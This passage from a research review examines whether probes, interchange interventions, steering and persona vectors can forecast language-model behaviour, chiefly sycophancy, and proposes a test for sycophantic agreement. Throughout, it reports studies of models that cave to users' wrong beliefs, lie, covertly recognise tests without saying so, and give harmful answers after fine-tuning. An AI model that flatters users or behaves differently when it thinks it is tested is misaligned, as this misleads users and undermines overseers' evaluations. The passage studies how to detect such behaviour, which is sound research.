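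How researchers train the ordinary probe may matter too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found in *Pretty Linear Liars* that penalizing large weights brings a probe's direction much closer to the one DAS finds.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the rate at which swaps succeed, did not reliably indicate which subspaces predict well. In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, swaps succeeded 91 to 95% of the time, but value probes there scored between 0.52 and 0.58 under a change of language, no better than random subspaces. In layers 11 and 13, swaps succeeded 54 to 64% of the time, yet the probes scored between 0.56 and 0.68. In Qwen, by contrast, subspaces with an IIA of 95% remained informative.

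One possible explanation is that gpt-oss's verdict is already fixed by the later layers. A subspace that stores the verdict controls the output perfectly, but it may carry little more information about errors than the model's confidence, which predicted errors barely better than chance. The earlier layers may still contain traces of how the model reached its verdict. Whatever the cause, a researcher who chose the layer with the highest IIA would have picked a poor layer for predicting errors.

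Campos and colleagues had gpt-oss answer without its usual reasoning. Reasoning may create another problem for all linear measures, including those based on DAS. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict whether the majority of a model's five answers would be right. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned at high effort, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.76. Neither probe was tested causally, but the gap suggests that a linear subspace can miss a substantial part of the available signal.

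### Prediction without a matching causal role

Some measures generalize well to a new kind of prompt even though nobody has shown that the model uses them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained ordinary probes to detect errors in plain sums, then applied them unchanged to sums inside written chains of reasoning. They were about 85% accurate, nearly as good as probes trained on the chains. However, the shift was mild, and the paper did not compare the probes with a causal measure.

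*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a predictor need not support the behavior it predicts. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of parentheses, using only examples that fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts a sequence if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that no point in the sequence have more closing parentheses before it than opening ones. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training set. The researchers then tested them on sequences such as "())(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

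Some attention heads distinguished positions that violate proper nesting from those that don't. Models whose heads did this on ordinary data usually followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. To test whether the heads caused this, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced all the attention patterns with uniform attention. In models with one type of head, which always attended to the violations, accuracy under the nesting rule fell. In models with a more common type, which attended to violations only if the sequence ended on one, accuracy rose. The presence of the second type therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though these heads made it follow the rule less often.

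They also trained 79 language models to turn English statements into questions. A head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", predicted whether a model would use grammatical structure on new sentences. Ablating these heads barely changed the models' behavior on those sentences.

These experiments use correlations across a population of similar models to predict which rule a model will follow, whereas Huang and colleagues predict which answers one model will get wrong. A developer with a single large model can't easily collect hundreds of comparable ones. But the results show that a causal role isn't necessary for prediction, and that an ablation on familiar inputs can be misleading. In the parentheses models, uniform attention lowered accuracy on ordinary data by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new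 data had a correlation of just 0.24.

Some of the smallest models classified sequences correctly on ordinary data, but on the new data they accepted any sequence that began with an opening parenthesis. That shortcut would have misclassified half of the negative examples in the training data, so the models can't have been relying on it there. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A causal test on familiar inputs could therefore find the mechanism the models use there and still lead to wrong predictions about their answers on new ones.

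In large models, too, the directions that generalize best can differ from those with the most useful effect on the output. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to distinguish true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. A direction learned from many domains together, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics, detected truth well in all of them. But pushing the model's activations along that direction made the model slightly less likely to favor correct answers, while pushing them along directions specific to one domain made it more likely. A researcher who kept only the directions that best steer the model toward correct answers would therefore discard the one that detects truth most widely.

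## Does the evidence extend to dispositions such as sycophancy?

A disposition is a tendency that shows only over many prompts, unlike a factual answer, which is right or wrong on its own. Sycophancy, for example, is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines it as a change in the model's answer caused by the user stating a belief. Agreement isn't sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer anyway, so detecting sycophancy requires asking the same question at least twice, with and without the stated belief.

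It is harder to say what a swap should do for a disposition, because dispositions are graded. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Swapping a representation of sycophancy should therefore change a probability, and the hypothesis has to specify by how much. There is also no agreed algorithm for giving in to a user, as there is for checking whether a price falls within a range.

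The word "sycophancy" may also cover several mechanisms. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can repeat the error, praise the user, or do both. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed activation directions for agreeing with wrong claims, agreeing with right claims, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Adding one direction to the activations mostly changed only the corresponding behavior. This steering evidence counts against any high-level model that represents sycophancy as a single variable.

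### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) turned traits such as sycophancy into directions that researchers can measure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. Starting from a description of the trait in ordinary language, an automated procedure collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

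v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. The projection of an activation onto v then measures the trait. *Persona Vectors* used such projections to predict how fine-tuning would change a trait, both from the training data before fine-tuning and from the shift in activations after it.

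Steering with the vectors changes behavior, but the evidence for the forecasts is correlational. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the further fine-tuning moved a model's response activations along an "evil" vector, the more evil its responses were. But processing text that expresses a trait may itself raise the projection, so the correlation doesn't show that the shift causes the behavior. A vector can also measure its trait poorly on new material. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a sycophancy vector reused on advice barely separated responses in which pushback was central from those with none (AUC-ROC 0.57).

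Persona directions may still help ordinary probes transfer across datasets. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2-3B play personas such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser, then kept the three directions along which the personas' activations varied most. Across ten datasets on deception and sycophancy, probes restricted to such directions usually transferred better than probes on whole activations. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, which again suggests more than one mechanism. Mahadik and Skapars did not intervene on the model, so these results are correlational.

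### How reliable is steering?

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first broad test of steering on individual inputs. They tested two chat models on 40 datasets of two-option questions, with each dataset covering one trait. For each question, they added a steering vector to the model's activations at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They then measured the logit difference between the option that shows the trait and the one that doesn't, and calculated its slope against the multiplier. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so steering had the opposite of the intended effect on them. Part of the variation in slope depended on whether the trait's option was labeled A or B, although they had balanced the labels.

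They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. If steering had a strong effect on a dataset's original prompts, it usually had a strong effect on the altered ones too, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 in Llama-2-7b and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14b. The more the instructions changed the model's unsteered behavior, the less well the vectors tended to transfer.

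Later work has partly explained the failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are well separated. However, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found no relationship between a probe's AUC-ROC and the effect of steering a model to acknowledge hints in its written reasoning. That comparison covered only four kinds of hint, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

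### Why a swap is stricter than a push

Steering and swapping both move an activation along chosen directions. In steering, the researcher chooses what multiple of the vector to add and can raise it until the behavior changes. In swapping, two real inputs determine the size of the move. Suppose a model agrees with a wrong claim whenever 2u + 0.3c exceeds 1, where u is 1 if the model has decided to defer to the user and 0 if not, and c measures cheerfulness, which lies between 0 and 1 on real prompts. Sycophantic replies are often cheerful, so a researcher might mistake c for sycophancy. Steering c up to 4 makes the model agree even when u is 0, because 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. But swapping c between real prompts changes the sum by at most 0.3, which never changes the answer, so the researcher can see that c doesn't determine whether the model agrees on those prompts.

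Steering also gives weak evidence about what a direction represents. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) changed sycophancy with vectors extracted for general roles, not for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering gpt-oss-20b with sycophancy features raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it with scheming features did.

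Changing a model's behavior by pushing its activations along a direction doesn't show that the model relies on that direction, even when the push is of natural size. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction that separates good from bad outcomes while Qwen3-4B moves through a maze. Some prompts announced that a wind would soon carry the model to a reward or a punishment. Adding the shift that the announcement normally causes along this direction changed 3.8% of actions, compared with at most 1% for other directions. But removing the direction only reduced the difference in actions between good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303. Backup copies could explain part of that result. After the model was trained on the maze, removing directions of this kind at three layers reduced the effect of the announcement by 19%, compared with 2% before training,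 so training can change how much a model relies on such directions.

A swap is a stricter test than steering, but it isn't conclusive, because it can still pass for the wrong reason if it links two unrelated directions, as in the example of gender and verbs.

### Causal tests of sycophancy

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to an interchange test of a disposition. The researchers gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice science questions, with and without a user's wrong opinion. They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the right answer recovered. If the prompt without the opinion is the starting input, this measures the opinion's total indirect effect (TIE). Finding how much of that effect is interaction would also require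 the reverse patch, from the run with the opinion into the run without it.

A control prompt contained no opinion but swapped the labels of the right answer and a wrong one, so the correct label changed for a reason unrelated to sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the last token began to undo the opinion's effect around layer 12, but the label swap's effect only from layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves its answer. Ablating a small set of the early heads that carry the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on plain prompts.

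Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in four new formats. The table compares the early heads' effects with those in the original format, except in the last row, which compares them with those in the second-turn format that names an answer.

| How the user applies pressure | Correlation of head effects | Shared heads among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open question | 0.85 | 8 |
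| Names a wrong answer in a second turn | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong answer without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" in a second turn | 0.27 | 4 |

The study thus meets the mediation and ablation standards, and its results carry over to some new contexts. According to the last row, a forecast built on stated opinions may fail when the user expresses only doubt. The experiments show which heads matter, but they don't show when the model will give in, because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which it gave in.

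Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used patching and ablation on a different set of heads, which carry a signal that a statement is false. Ablating these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy moved only from 69% to 70%. Chen and colleagues' ablation had the opposite effect because it removed the influence of the user's opinion rather than the signal that a statement is false.

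Pandey's most important result for forecasting compares Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B. Meta changed only the later training between the two versions, and sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%. Of the 72 heads most involved in sycophancy in each version, 57 in the old one and 51 in the new one were also among the 72 most involved in judging false statements. Finding this shared mechanism in both versions would therefore not have been enough to predict their rates of sycophancy.

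### Honesty and awareness of being tested

Most of the evidence on honesty and on awareness of being tested is weaker. Deception probes may detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. The probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) did not consistently track actual lying, and they could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions when the response made no claim that could be true or false.

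Probes for awareness of being tested appear to work better when the label is the type of prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best probe separated test prompts from ordinary use with an AUC-ROC of 0.86. But adding such a probe's direction at one layer changed the AUC measured from behavior by at most 0.017 in three models. Steering had more effect in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where it changed how often several of the six models mentioned being tested.

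A prompt can come from a test without the model recognizing it as one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt, but ten probes and two other kinds of readout all failed to recover it reliably. Some of the failure may come from a mismatch between the readouts, which came from the original model, and the sign, which mostly tracks exam-like questions. The sign appeared in replies to 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark. Even so, the experiment tested only for a correlation between the readouts and the sign, and did not find a reliable one.

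The strongest ablation result concerns a broader disposition. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that none of 2,100 responses were misaligned when the researchers kept a certain subspace out of the activations, compared with 27.5% when they kept out a random subspace of the same size.

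### Forecasts that don't look inside the model

An internal measure of a disposition also has to compete with forecasts from behavior. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to be sycophantic or to give unsafe advice on one topic, then measured the same trait on others. The two rates nearly followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

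Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When they fitted the line to four models and applied it to the fifth, it explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. For sycophancy, the two rates were roughly equal. The method forecasts an overall rate, not which replies will be sycophantic, and it needs other models' results on the new topic.

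Forecasting how strengthening one trait will change another is harder. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 24 traits. The effects of fine-tuning a model were best predicted by the effects of the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Asking for the trait in a system prompt reached 0.58, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35.

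### A possible test of sycophantic agreement

None of these studies specifies an output for every swap and then uses the result to forecast behavior in new contexts. A test of sycophantic agreement could do both with a high-level model that has three variables:

- Own = the answer the model gives when the user states no opinion
- Stated = the answer the user proposes
- Defer = whether the model gives in
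- Output = Stated if Defer is true, and Own otherwise

The researcher would collect four-option questions that the model answers correctly on its own, then present each one with a user's wrong opinion in two contexts. The model usually resists the opinion when the user asks for blunt corrections, but gives in when the user says that criticism is upsetting. Claims of expertise would make a poor contrast, since *When Truth Is Overridden* found that they hardly changed how often models gave in. The researcher would then use distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a subspace for each variable.

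Suppose that in one run Own is A, Stated is B, and the model resists. In another run, on a different question, Own is C, Stated is D, and the model gives in. Each run is the source for the other.

| Swapped from the other run | Output when the base run resists | Output when the base run gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | D |
| Own | C | D |
| Stated | A | B |
| Defer | B | C |
| Defer and Stated | D | C |

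The fourth row is the most informative because neither run gives the predicted outputs, B and C, without the swap. The first output would be D instead of B if the supposed Defer subspace stored the source's final answer, and A if the model didn't use the subspace. The researcher could also predict rates, to allow for a graded trait. If the model gives in on 10% of questions in one context and 80% in another, swapping Defer from the second into the first should raise the rate to about 80%. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes humanlike traits to models, also recommends checking that an intervention changes its target more than related behaviors. Here, swapping Defer should change agreement much more than praise.

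To test the forecast, the researcher would freeze the subspaces and hold out whole kinds of context, such as described opinions and second-turn pressure. The researcher should take the reading at the end of the user's message, before a long reply, because running the model for a single-token answer takes as little compute as forecasting it. Counterfactual simulation with the new prompt's Defer value would produce one score, the share of swaps after which the model gives in. An ordinary probe, trained on the same prompts at the same position to predict giving in, would provide a baseline, as would a persona vector's projection and the model's average rate of giving in across familiar contexts. Doubt-only prompts need separate treatment because Stated has no value there, so the high-level model makes no prediction. If the Defer swaps pass but the probe ranks the held-out prompts as well as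 the simulation score does, the researcher has located a cause of giving in without improving the forecast.
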